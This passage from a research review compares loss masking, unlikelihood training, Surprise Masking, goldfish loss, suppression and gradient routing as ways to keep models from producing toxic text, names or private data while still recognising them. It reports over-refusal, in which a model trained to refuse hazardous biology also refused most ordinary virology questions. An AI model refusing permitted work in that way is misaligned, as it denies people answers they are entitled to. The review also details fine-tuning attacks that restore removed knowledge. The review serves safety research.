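loss = −Σ [(1 − lᵢ) log pᵢ + lᵢ fᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. The masked version sets fᵢ to zero, and the unlikelihood version sets it to log(1 − pᵢ). The minus sign in front of the sum turns this into the unlikelihood loss from the first section.

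The formula requires a label for every token, but the labels can come from a decision about any stretch of text. In the toxicity experiment, a classifier scores whole sentences, and every token takes the label of its sentence. In the name experiment, only the tokens of a name are labeled 1.

A developer can choose the labelling unit and the training unit separately. Abuse often lies in a combination of ordinary words, so a classifier may need a whole sentence to judge it. But the loss is computed for each token, so the developer can mask the loss on all of a flagged sentence or only part of it. Rathi and Radford did the latter, using sentence labels to train a classifier that then judged single tokens.

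Giving every token the label of its sentence also masks the loss on the harmless words in a flagged sentence, so the model gets no training signal from them. Some of these words come just after an insult, and predicting them would have trained the model to use the insult as context.

### How a masked insult affects later predictions

A forum post might read, "The council has closed the pool again. Those idiots couldn't run a bath. Sorry, I shouldn't insult people who are doing their best." The classifier might flag only the second sentence.

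The model trains on the first sentence as usual. When it reaches "Those", it computes probabilities for the next token, but the loss on "idiots" is zero, so this term doesn't make the word more or less likely. The loss on the rest of the sentence is also zero. Masking only "idiots" would have trained the model to write "couldn't run a bath" after an insult.

The model still processes "idiots" into an internal representation, a list of numbers that later positions can use. It later has to predict "insult" after "Sorry, I shouldn't", and this token has the ordinary loss. If the model has not detected the earlier abuse, it might give "insult" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. If it has, the probability might be 0.2 and the loss 1.6. Training therefore adjusts the parameters that represent "idiots" so that the abuse is easier to detect from later positions. Deleting the second sentence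 would remove this training signal and leave an apology for abuse that is no longer in the text.

Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, found that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters learned to respond to a masked phrase but did not write it unprompted. They inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails, ended each email with the same notice, and masked the loss on the phrase. After fine-tuning, the model produced the notice in 89% of samples when prompted with the phrase, compared with 75% without masking. The masked model never wrote the phrase unprompted in 100 samples, while the unmasked model did so in 6% of them.

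Text can also do harm when the model still reads it but isn't trained to predict it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with plausible but wrong words, then masked the loss at those positions. The masked models predicted clean text no better than models trained on the corrupted text without a mask. Keeping the loss and adding a marker to each wrong word, so that later predictions could take it into account, undid about 40% of the damage.

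The harm in that experiment came from words that did not fit the text after them. A real insult in a thread does fit, because people wrote the replies in response to it. Masking suits text that a model should not write but can learn from reading, and is much less suited to false or corrupted text.

### Toxic Reddit posts in OLMo's last stretch of training

Wang and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so they repeated the last 1,020 training steps of OLMo 1B, about 4 billion tokens. They could do this because OLMo's developers had published its intermediate versions and its training data. That data, the Dolma corpus, had already been through a strict toxicity filter, so the model had been trained on little abusive text.

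The researchers replaced some of the original documents in this last stretch with about 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. They used the same classifier as Dolma's creators to score each sentence between 0 and 1. Sentences below 0.0001 were labeled "not toxic", those above 0.99 "definitely toxic", and the rest "possibly toxic".

The table shows how each model was trained on the three bands. Its last column gives perplexity on harmless Reddit text the models had not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

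| Model | Not toxic, 97M tokens | Possibly toxic, 81M | Definitely toxic, 34M | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Full training | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masking | ordinary loss | masked | masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | unlikelihood | 17.91 |

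The control is the released OLMo 1B, which finished training on the original data. It is in effect the result of document filtering, which removes the 97 million harmless tokens along with the rest. The low-risk baseline deletes only individual toxic sentences from the same documents. Masking trains the model to predict the same sentences as the low-risk baseline, but keeps the toxic ones in its context. The three models therefore come close to separating the effect of the unit (document or sentence) from the effect of the action (deletion or masking).

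Wang and colleagues measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, and scoring the output with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. To measure recognition, they used 8,000 labelled examples to train a linear probe that separates toxic from harmless comments based on the model's last-layer activations. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one.

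The fully trained model wrote much more toxic text than any other. The control wrote the least but was the worst at recognition. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so improvement required exposure to toxic text. Both versions of SLUNG beat full training on recognition and wrote far less toxic text.

Deleting toxic sentences instead of whole documents thus improved the model's predictions of harmless Reddit text, but not its recognition of abuse. Masking the loss on those sentences instead of deleting them improved recognition and left perplexity about the same.

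Masking's advantage over full training on recognition is surprising, since both models read the same toxic text. One possible reason is that ordinary training shapes the last layer mainly to predict the next word. Inside a masked sentence there is no loss for that prediction, so the last layer may retain more general information about the sentence that the probe can detect.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. Recognition improved in all of them, and the two SLUNG models still offered the best trade-offs between recognition and toxic output. The probe is a limited measure of understanding because it shows only that information about toxicity is present in the model's activity and easy to extract with labelled examples. A model can have that information and still fail to use it when a user asks whether a comment is abusive.

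### More toxic text, and the cost of unlikelihood

In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues trained models on 1 billion tokens and varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text steadily improved recognition under both full training and masking. It also made the models write more toxic text, but the increase was much smaller with masking. Unlikelihood was competitive when there was little toxic text but fell behind masking when there was more. The researchers trained only one model for each setting.

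The small increase under masking comes from sentences the mask didn't cover. Some toxic sentences may have scored below the threshold and kept their ordinary loss, and harmless sentences from hostile threads can still have a hostile tone.

Masking can use a very cautious threshold because masking a harmless sentence only means the model isn't trained to write it. The masking covered every sentence that scored above 0.0001. These sentences contained more than half of the inserted tokens, and many of them must have been harmless. Wang and colleagues tried applying unlikelihood to the middle band too, but this slightly damaged the model, so they restricted it to the top band.

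Even then, unlikelihood had a drawback on harmless Reddit text. The low-risk baseline and masking each lowered perplexity there by about 1.6 points relative to the control, while unlikelihood lowered it by only 0.9. On ordinary Dolma text, all four retrained models had perplexity between 10.82 and 10.83. Harmless Reddit posts share slang, tone and subjects with toxic ones, so penalizing the toxic sentences probably makes the whole style less likely. A developer who wants a model to talk naturally in places where abuse occurs therefore has a reason to prefer masking.

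### Facts about authors without their names

The second experiment concerns copyright. A developer may want a model to know about a protected work without reproducing it. Wang and colleagues used names as a simple stand-in for protected text. Their data came from TOFU, which contains questions and answers about fictional authors, so OLMo could not have known the facts beforehand.

They fine-tuned OLMo 1B for three epochs on the answers alone, flagging the authors' names, and then tested it with the questions. One answer states that Roshni Rahman is best known for her chick lit. Masking trains the model only on the other words but lets it read the name, so it still learns to predict "chick lit" after seeing "Roshni Rahman".

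The table gives percentages. An answer counts as containing a name if it includes the first or last name of any invented author. GPT-4o judged correctness, and an answer counted as partly correct if it contained some true information that was not in the question.

| Model | Contains a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Direct training | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
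| Masking | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The untrained model uses names at the highest rate, although it has never read about these people. It copies the names from the question by restating the subject at the start of its answer. The rate is lower after direct training, presumably because some training answers refer to the author by a pronoun or open in another way.

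The same openings probably explain how masking reduced names to 4.1% without penalizing them. An answer can begin with a name, with "She" or with "Critics", and training on the other openings makes the masked names less likely, as in the first section's example. When asked what Rahman is best known for, the masked model began with "She" and correctly answered chick lit.

Models trained with either version of SLUNG gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than models trained directly. The difference between the two versions is within the variation across three runs.

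The experiment is weaker as a test of copyright protection. When the question was about the author Jaime Vasquez, the unlikelihood model's answer left out his name but praised "his meticulous research, unique perspective, and the sensitivity" of his treatment of complex themes, nearly word for word as in the training answer. Copyright normally protects an author's wording, which the model still learned. To protect the wording, a developer would have to mask whole sentences, and the model would then learn much less from them.

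### Inability or lack of habit

The phrase "understand but not generate" could mean that a model cannot write something, or only that it seldom does. Wang and colleagues say their method prevents models from ever learning to generate the unwanted text, but their tests measure how often models generate it.

Lack of habit is the more likely explanation for names. OLMo could already copy a name from a question, and a short fine-tuning run with no penalty on names is unlikely to have destroyed that ability. Directly asking the model to repeat the author's name would have tested this. Separately counting how often it could name an author from a description, which requires recall instead of copying, would also have helped test it.

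The toxicity test has a similar weakness, because the models generated text by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. An insult could become far more likely and still never appear in the output. Kosireddy and Lucas avoided greedy decoding for this reason, and Tyagi and colleagues drew 128 samples per prompt in their later work on private data.

Masking can leave a model truly unable to produce information when the flagged tokens are its only source. Kosireddy and Lucas also masked an invented email signature with a postal address and phone number. When prompted with the signature's opening words, the model trained with masking reproduced it in none of 100 samples, and the model trained without masking reproduced it in all 100. The phone number would have appeared nowhere else in the data, whereas insults mostly consist of words that also appear in other contexts.

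Adversarial fine-tuning would help show whether the masked model has a hidden ability to produce abusive text. A researcher could train the masked model and the low-risk baseline on increasing amounts of toxic text, and measure how much each needed before it became as abusive as the fully trained model. If the masked model needed less, its earlier training had left it with that ability. This seems likely, because fine-tuning undid the effect of masking sooner than the effect of removal in the medical experiment.

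Wang and colleagues left pretraining from scratch and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to future work. Rathi and Radford have since pretrained models with masking from the start, but they studied medicine rather than toxicity. Their masked model answered poorly, which shows a limit to the "understand" half as well. Their filter had masked most of the medical facts, whereas Wang and colleagues masked an author's name and left the facts about the author in the loss. No published study appears to have repeated the toxicity experiment with a model pretrained from scratch.

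Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, dispute the premise that a model should not learn to produce what it has to recognise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and it also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. When they added training to give the hazardous answers after a special token, it refused only 33 of them. In further runs, the more hazardous answers a model retained, the better its refusals distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones. They assume that users never get the weights. They did not test masking, so their results do not show whether reading the hazardous answers without learning to write them would have been enough.

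## Masking surprising spans to keep private data out

The medical and toxicity filters use classifiers that detect a subject or a tone. A password has neither, but it is very hard to guess, and a language model can measure how improbable it is. Surprise Masking, a method from Tyagi and colleagues at OpenAI, runs the training text through a publicly available reference model and masks the loss on spans to which that model assigns low probability. As in the toxicity experiment, the masked text stays in the context.

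The method is meant to mask private content, which here means text that the reference model has never seen. An email address that appears all over the web may be sensitive, but it isn't private in this sense, so the method may well leave it unmasked.

### From token losses to a mask

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the text into windows, for example every run of four neighbouring tokens, so that the windows overlap.
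2. Average the reference model's loss over the tokens in each window. This average is the window's surprise.
3. Set a threshold. The global version uses the same one everywhere, while the local version ranks each window against its neighbours.
4. Select every window whose surprise reaches the threshold.

The simplest version then masks every token in a selected window. A stricter version masks a token only if it lies in several selected windows. A last step, duplicate propagation, also masks exact copies of a masked span in related records.

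Suppose a file contains the line `password = "kV9tRz2mQ"`, surrounded by predictable code. The table uses invented but plausible losses and windows of four tokens.

| Position | Token | Loss | Surprise of the window starting here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | password | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | = | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | opening quote | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | kV | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | t | 5.0 | 6.2 |
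| 7 | Rz | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 9 | mQ | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | closing quote | 1.0 | below 1 |
| 11 | line break | 0.2 | below 1 |
| 12 | connect | 0.8 | below 1 |

A threshold of 2 selects the windows that start at positions 1 to 9. The simplest version would mask all twelve tokens, although the password has only six. Only the password's tokens lie in four selected windows, so a rule that masks a token only if it lies in four would mask exactly the password. With a threshold of 3.5, that rule would mask only the tokens at positions 6 and 7. The model could then learn the password's other four tokens, and an attacker would have only two left to guess.

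The example also shows why a span can be a better unit than a token. A misspelt variable name might have a loss of 6, more than either digit in the password, so any single-token cutoff low enough to mask the digits would mask the misspelling too. But if the tokens around the misspelling have losses of 0.3, every window containing it averages about 1.7, below the threshold.

Tyagi and colleagues prove a limit on what the simplest version can miss. If the global threshold is τ and windows have n tokens, a span of m tokens (at least n) that stays entirely unmasked has a probability under the reference model of at least

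exp(−nτ⌈m/n⌉)

where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up. For eight tokens, windows of four and a threshold of 2, this is exp(−16). Someone sampling from the public model in the same context would therefore produce the span within about 9 million attempts on average. The proof does not cover the version that requires agreement, which masks less.

### Private values and coding habits

In the main experiment, Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 11,250 synthetic chats about programming with ExStruct. ExStruct is a spreadsheet-processing library released after the model's knowledge cutoff, so any skill with it had to come from the chats. In 10,000 of the chats, the answer contained one of 100 private values (usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery credentials), and each value appeared in 100 chats.

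To test for leaks, the researchers gave the trained model roughly the first three quarters of a value and sampled 128 continuations. They counted the value as extracted if any continuation could be turned into the missing part with edits amounting to at most 35% of its length.

Training without a mask left 66.3% of the private values extractable. The strongest setting of Surprise Masking, which covered 98% of the private tokens, reduced this to 2.3%, and no value was extracted exactly. The model trained with this setting solved 67% of the test tasks within five attempts, compared with 61% without masking, but the difference could be noise. A weaker setting that covered 59% of the private tokens still left a third of the values extractable, so the mask has to cover nearly all the private tokens.

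In a pretraining test with GPT-2 small, masking reduced extraction from 97% to 2%. Every model had first trained on some of the private code without a mask, so masking worked despite that earlier exposure.

A second experiment looked at coding habits, which can reveal who wrote a program. Ten invented users each had a harmless habit, such as ending Python statements with semicolons. The researchers used the local version with two-token windows and measured how often the model showed a user's habit in at least one of five answers. The table gives percentages after fine-tuning, with the habit results in the last column.

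| Mask | Private values extracted | Habits displayed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 23.6 | 35.0 |
| Surprise Masking | 2.3 | 1.3 | 38.3 |
| Exact labels | 0.0 | 1.0 | 39.2 |
| Random, same number of tokens | 66 to 80 | 8.5 | 37.8 |
| Goldfish loss, one token in three | no figure given | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| Trained privacy filter | no figure given | 23.9 | 40.0 |

Exact masking uses the labels of the planted text, which a developer with real data wouldn't have. The trained filter, described in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), is a token classifier that finds spans in eight privacy categories. It did little to prevent extraction of the private values and had no effect on habits, presumably because the text that shows a habit, such as a semicolon, isn't personal information.

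### Repeated copies

Random masking failed on the private values because each had 100 copies. If a new random mask covers a tenth of the tokens in each copy, the model still trains on any given token of a value in about 90 of the copies.

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced goldfish loss, which avoids this by masking every copy of a passage in the same places. It runs the preceding tokens, 13 in the recommended setting, through a hash function, a fixed calculation whose result looks random. The result determines whether to mask the next token, and about one token in k is masked. The model never learns to predict the masked tokens in that passage, so it has to guess them when generating text, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the memorised wording.

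Goldfish loss works well against verbatim copying of long passages. After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a conventionally trained 7-billion-parameter model reproduced 84 of them, while one trained with Goldfish loss at k = 4 reproduced none. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) also found much less copying in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and *Democratizing AI* (2025) found the same in models of 70 billion and 405 billion.

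Short values are harder to protect this way. In an illustration by Hans and colleagues, one token in three is masked, and the model gives trained tokens a probability of 0.999 and masked ones 0.95. The chance of reproducing 256 tokens falls from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%. A masked piece of a password would be much harder to guess than the 0.95 in this example implies, but the hash may not select any part of the password. The hash also depends on the code before the password, so different files can mask different parts of it and together expose the whole value. Hans and colleagues warn of such leaks from near-duplicates.

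Goldfish loss also greatly reduced the number of programming tasks the model solved. This may be because its gaps are fixed, so the model never learned some of the tokens in ExStruct's standard calls.

Surprise Masking can miss repeated copies of private data. The reference model predicts each token from the text before it, so when a password appears a second time in the same file, the model can predict it from the first appearance, and the second copy may fall below the masking threshold. Duplicate propagation is meant to catch such copies, but it requires an exact token match, so it would miss an account number retyped without the hyphens.

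*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a second copy of a secret in the same file is less dangerous than a copy elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to answer bank customers and include a four-digit reference code. When the customer's message contained the code, the model learned to copy it. If the message then no longer showed the code, the median code ranked little better than chance among the 10,000 possibilities, even after 64 appearances in training. When the training messages hid the code, the model had to memorise it, and the median code ranked first after 16 appearances.

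Secrets that appear fewer than 16 times are not safe either. In a model trained on screenshots, the median secret that appeared twice ranked first among 20,000 candidates when the training data also contained secrets that appeared 8 or 16 times. A secret that appeared once ranked in the top 1%. One or two unmasked copies in files with nothing to copy from may therefore undo much of the benefit of masking the others.

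### Masking spans or dropping whole examples

Tyagi and colleagues also used the same selected tokens to drop whole chats. The extraction rate was 2.0%, about the same as with masking, but the model solved only 28% of the tasks, compared with 67% with masking. Only 293 chats were left, so the filter had removed at least 957 of the 1,250 chats that contained no private value. The model trained on those 293 chats about 77 times, compared with two passes over the full set, so repetition probably caused some of the drop in performance.

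Hiding the selected tokens from later ones, in addition to masking their loss, brought no clear improvement. In the medical experiment, however, hiding the flagged words made the knowledge much harder to restore. Unlike the text after a medical term, the text after a random password reveals almost nothing about it, so leaving the password in the context does little harm. Each test used a single training run.

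### Cleaning a dataset for release

A developer who wants to publish a dataset has to delete the private text, because a loss mask protects only the trained model. Wrongly deleting a token does more harm than wrongly masking one, because the deleted token is missing for every later user of the dataset. A masked token still serves as context during training, and the model can often learn the same thing from other examples.

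The results were correspondingly weaker. On a collection of credentials in real code, the surprise score ranked a credential character above an ordinary one 90% of the time. But credentials are rare, so any threshold that caught most of them also removed too much ordinary code, and F1 was only 0.47. The surprise score still beat two rule-based scanners, Gitleaks and detect-secrets, but not OpenAI's privacy filter or CredSweeper, a specialised credential detector.

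On a benchmark covering 82 types of personal information, Surprise Masking scored an F1 of 0.29. The privacy filter scored 0.33 with its standard settings and 0.51 with a tuned threshold, and a classifier trained on the benchmark's own categories scored 0.79. Surprise Masking did best at finding useless lines that an attacker had inserted into programs, with an F1 of 0.64. An earlier method based on model probabilities had a reported F1 of 0.24 on the original version of that data, but the researchers had to test Surprise Masking on a reconstruction.

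### Surprise and excess loss

A reference model can also help a developer choose which tokens to learn. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, trained a reference model on a small body of curated text, then scored each token in a larger corpus by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Training used only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss, which are those the model still predicts poorly but a reference model shows to be learnable. After further training this way on mathematical web pages, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38% on mathematics tests, compared with 22% after ordinary training on the same pages.

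The table compares the two methods, using invented average losses per token and a surprise threshold of 2.

| Text | Model in training | Public reference | Curated reference | Surprise Masking | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random password | 8 | 8 | 8 | masks it | 0 |
| Rare fact that the curated text covers | 6 | 6 | 1 | masks it | 5 |
| Rare fact that neither reference has learned | 6 | 6 | 6 | masks it | 0 |
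| Common code | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | trains on it | 0 |

Surprise Masking treats all three unfamiliar texts alike. Rho-1 keeps the useful fact if the curated text covers it, but otherwise can't distinguish it from the password. Rho-1 also doesn't reliably exclude the password. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, about half of the tokens already had a consistently low loss, so their excess loss was probably near zero. A 60% quota may have to include some tokens like these, in which case a password with a slightly positive excess loss could be included too.

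Lin and colleagues also tried dropping the tokens with the highest reference loss, which is much closer to Surprise Masking. Dropping 30% of tokens raised the average mathematics score from 21.5% to 23.9%, while dropping half lowered it to 20.7%. Many of the tokens that their models learned poorly came from gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references. This may be why mistakenly masking some surprising text does little harm to training.

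### When surprise is a poor signal

Masking surprising spans misses unwanted text that is predictable and masks useful text that is surprising. A password such as "password123" would have a low loss. Tyagi and colleagues found that the surprise score could not distinguish invented citations from real ones at all, since both combine plausible authors, titles and dates. The score was only slightly better than chance on documents where the privacy risk came from combinations of ordinary facts. Insecure code was also hard to separate from secure code.

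They recommend checking the score on a labelled sample that resembles the real data, and this check predicted performance well in most of their tests. But on documents with rules about what they may disclose, the score ranked unwanted text above other text 74% of the time in the sample and only 53% of the time in the real test. Guessing would give 50%. The training results also come from code for a single library, where private values stand out more than they would in most prose.

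*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different reference model to handle useful but unfamiliar text. It splits the private records into two halves, trains the reference on one half and the final model on the other, and penalises any token that the final model predicts better than the reference does. With a weight of 1, the penalty cancels the token's ordinary gradient, so it works like a loss mask for that token. Both models can learn a new library function that appears in both halves, but only one can memorise a password that appears in one half.

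In tests on student essays and clinical cases, this method removed most of the memorisation and made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while Goldfish loss had little effect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not compare the method with Surprise Masking. The final model learns from only half of the data, and the method depends on keeping each person's private details in one half. If a password appears in both halves, both models can memorise it, and the penalty may never apply.

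## Training against flagged text, or routing it to separate weights

Filters remove flagged text from the training data, while loss masks leave it in but don't train the model to predict it. With either method, the model still learns from the target-domain text that the classifier misses. Two other methods try to counter this by training on the flagged text. Suppression trains the model to predict that text badly. Gradient routing lets the model learn it, but mainly in a small set of weights that the developer later deletes.

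### Suppression during pretraining

For DETER, Glarou and Jaggi used the same target domain and educational web pages as in the medical experiment. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They used a classifier to rank documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. They then trained the models against the top quarter of the removed text, or 5% of the corpus.

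The two cut-offs differ because errors have different consequences. On labelled test documents, the 20% cut caught 99% of the medical ones, but only 45% of the documents it caught were medical. The 5% cut caught half of the medical documents, and 94% of its catch was medical. Suppression needs the higher precision because it trains the model against every document in the set.

Ordinary pretraining ran on the remaining 80% of the corpus. Every 50 steps, the program took one step of gradient ascent on the medical documents, at five times the usual learning rate (three times for the largest model). At 1.03 billion parameters, there were about 1,250 ascent steps and 63,000 ordinary ones, so the ascent steps added about 2% to the compute.

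Gradient ascent tends to damage finished models, but here 50 steps of ordinary training repair the damage before the next suppression step. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same loss to the same documents after pretraining a filtered model of 521 million parameters, an attacker needed only about 5% more fine-tuning than after filtering alone. When they applied it during pretraining, the attacker needed 13.5 times as much.

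They also tried six other suppression losses on the smallest model. One stopped lowering a token's probability once it fell below that of a uniform guess, and others trained the model to imitate a weaker one. Plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance and general ability. They did not test the unlikelihood loss, which Wang and colleagues had used on toxic sentences.

The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of recent gradients. If suppression steps and ordinary steps share these averages, steps of each kind influence later steps of the other. Glarou and Jaggi therefore kept separate averages for each, which proved essential but used 33% to 50% more memory for training. In a test on the smallest model, shared averages raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.6, while separate ones raised it by 0.57.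 Sharing also raised the medical loss much more than separate averages did, but nearly all of that extra increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

### How much fine-tuning undoes it

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the PubMed attack from the medical experiment. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached the unfiltered model's loss fastest. The table covers the 1.03-billion-parameter models. The loss columns give differences from the unfiltered model before the attack. For questions, the loss is on the correct answer.

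| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, the attack took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression harmed biology performance less than token removal did. Suppression's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4, 13.5 and 20 times at the larger sizes. The researchers pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest.

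All the attacks are short. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the attacker needed about three steps to undo document filtering, six to undo token removal and 51 to undo suppression. The longest attack used 2.09 million tokens, only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. The short attack on the filtered model is less surprising because that model's loss on PubMed papers started only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's.

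The suppressed models started much further from the unfiltered model. At 521 million parameters, the suppressed model's PubMed loss was 11.1 higher than the unfiltered model's. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of only 10.8, so the suppressed model was probably doing worse than random guessing. Part of the attacker's work may therefore have been undoing an extreme bias against medical words rather than teaching the model medicine.

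Results on medical questions give some support to this reading. When the models of that size reached the target loss on PubMed papers, none answered medical questions as well as the unfiltered model. Their loss on correct answers was higher than the unfiltered model's, by 1.5 after document filtering and by 2.3 after token removal or suppression. The suppressed model needed almost nine times as much fine-tuning as the token-removal model to reach the target loss, but it was then no worse on the medical questions.

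Glarou and Jaggi also ran a longer attack on the two largest models, using up to 16 million tokens. At the end, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models trained with document filtering, but about as well as models trained with token removal. Suppression therefore seems to delay an attacker more than token removal does, but the difference in medical knowledge does not last. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining the two methods, which they have not yet tried.

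Starting late helps suppression but weakens filtering. At 521 million parameters, the attack took 16 times as long as with filtering alone when suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining, and 13.5 times as long when it began at the start. But the late start did more damage to biology. The researchers suggest that a model has to develop distinct representations of medicine before suppression can act on them selectively, and that larger models reach this point earlier.

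### Token filtering tested a second time

These experiments also replicate token filtering. Both studies found token removal harder to undo than document filtering, but by very different margins. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took about nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. In the replication, it took 1.3 times as much at the smallest model size, 1.5 times at the next two and 2.2 times at the largest.

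The filtering rates may explain part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter always removed 20% of tokens, while their token filter hid only 15% at the three smaller sizes. They chose that rate so that the filter reduced general ability as much as suppression did. They raised it to 20% for the largest model, so the jump from 1.5 to 2.2 can't be attributed to model size alone. The rest of the difference could come from the different model sizes, classifiers or fine-tuning settings.

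The two studies also seem to disagree about RMU, which pushes a finished model's activations (the numbers that represent a text inside the network) towards a random direction on target text. At a middle layer, it minimises

‖h(target text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retained text) − h₀(retained text)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the model before RMU. The random direction u is scaled by a constant c, and α sets how strongly the second term keeps the activations for other text unchanged. In Glarou and Jaggi's version, the updates change only part of three neighbouring layers.

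RMU was easier to undo than document filtering in the original study and harder in the replication because the two studies applied it to different kinds of model. The original study used a model that had trained on medical text, so most of the knowledge was presumably still in the weights that RMU had not changed. Glarou and Jaggi used a model whose training data had already been filtered to remove medical documents. Their result therefore measures what RMU adds to filtering. Undoing both took 34% to 47% more fine-tuning than undoing filtering alone, and this increase did not clearly grow with model size.

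### Suppressing whole documents or only medical tokens

Glarou and Jaggi varied the unit of suppression in 113-million-parameter models while keeping the filtered corpus the same. They compared training against whole medical documents with training against only the medical tokens in them, using two token masks. One mask covered every token that a classifier labelled medical, about 73% of the tokens in such documents, and the other covered only the 20% with the highest scores.

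The rise in loss on biology abstracts, divided by the rise on PubMed papers, measures how far the damage spread. A lower ratio means more selective suppression. With whole documents, the ratio was 1.11, and the attack took 3.05 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. One token mask lowered the ratio to 1.04, but the attack then took only 2.43 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. The other mask gave nearly the same results as whole documents, with a ratio of 1.12 and 2.94 times as many tokens.

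A second set of runs with another optimiser gave a more regular pattern. Both masks were more selective than whole documents, with ratios of 1.01 and 1.03 compared with 1.08, but slightly easier to undo, at 1.81 and 1.96 times compared with 2.00. Suppressing tokens rather than documents therefore tends to spare more biology but resist fine-tuning less, though the differences are small. Every ratio is above 1, so at this size performance on biology abstracts dropped at least as much as on medical papers, whether tokens or whole documents were suppressed.

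Glarou and Jaggi warn that some of the weaker resistance may come from errors in the token labels rather than from the smaller unit itself. Token masks also train the model against less text, which could weaken resistance too. And the test left little room for token masks to improve results, since most tokens in the chosen documents were medical. Glarou and Jaggi expect the masks to be more useful if suppression has to draw on documents that mix medicine with other subjects.

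### Routing what a model learns to removable weights

In ordinary training, every token can change every weight. Gradient routing restricts this by multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update for weight j on text x is

change in weight j = −(learning rate) × mⱼ(x) × (gradient of the loss for weight j)

where mⱼ(x) is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, and the loss is the ordinary one. If all target text may change only a certain group of weights, the developer can delete that group after training and remove much of what the text taught.

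The case for routing rests on target text that is unlabelled. If the labels were perfect, filtering would be a simpler way to do the same job. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed that the chosen weights also absorb what the model learns from this unlabelled text. Once these weights have been trained on labelled examples of a subject, they help to predict unlabelled text on that subject too. That leaves a smaller prediction error for changes in the other weights to correct.

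In their simplest demonstration, on a model of 303 million parameters, they routed the training updates from a single word, "California", through only one of the many numbers in the model's internal representation. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

To test removal, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. The target was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers, routed selected tokens from the labelled stories to these neurons, and deleted them after training. A short round of training on other stories then repaired the damage from the deletion.

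The labels in this experiment covered whole stories, while the routing acted on tokens inside them. When every target story was labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 target stories. But routing reduced performance on the stories they wanted to keep, and routing more text reduced it further.

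An older method of training separate modules did not absorb unlabelled text in this way. It trained one module on labelled target stories and another on everything else, with only one active at a time. The general module therefore had to learn the unlabelled target stories, and deleting the target-story module removed nothing useful. Absorption seems to require that the removable weights take part in predicting unlabelled text.

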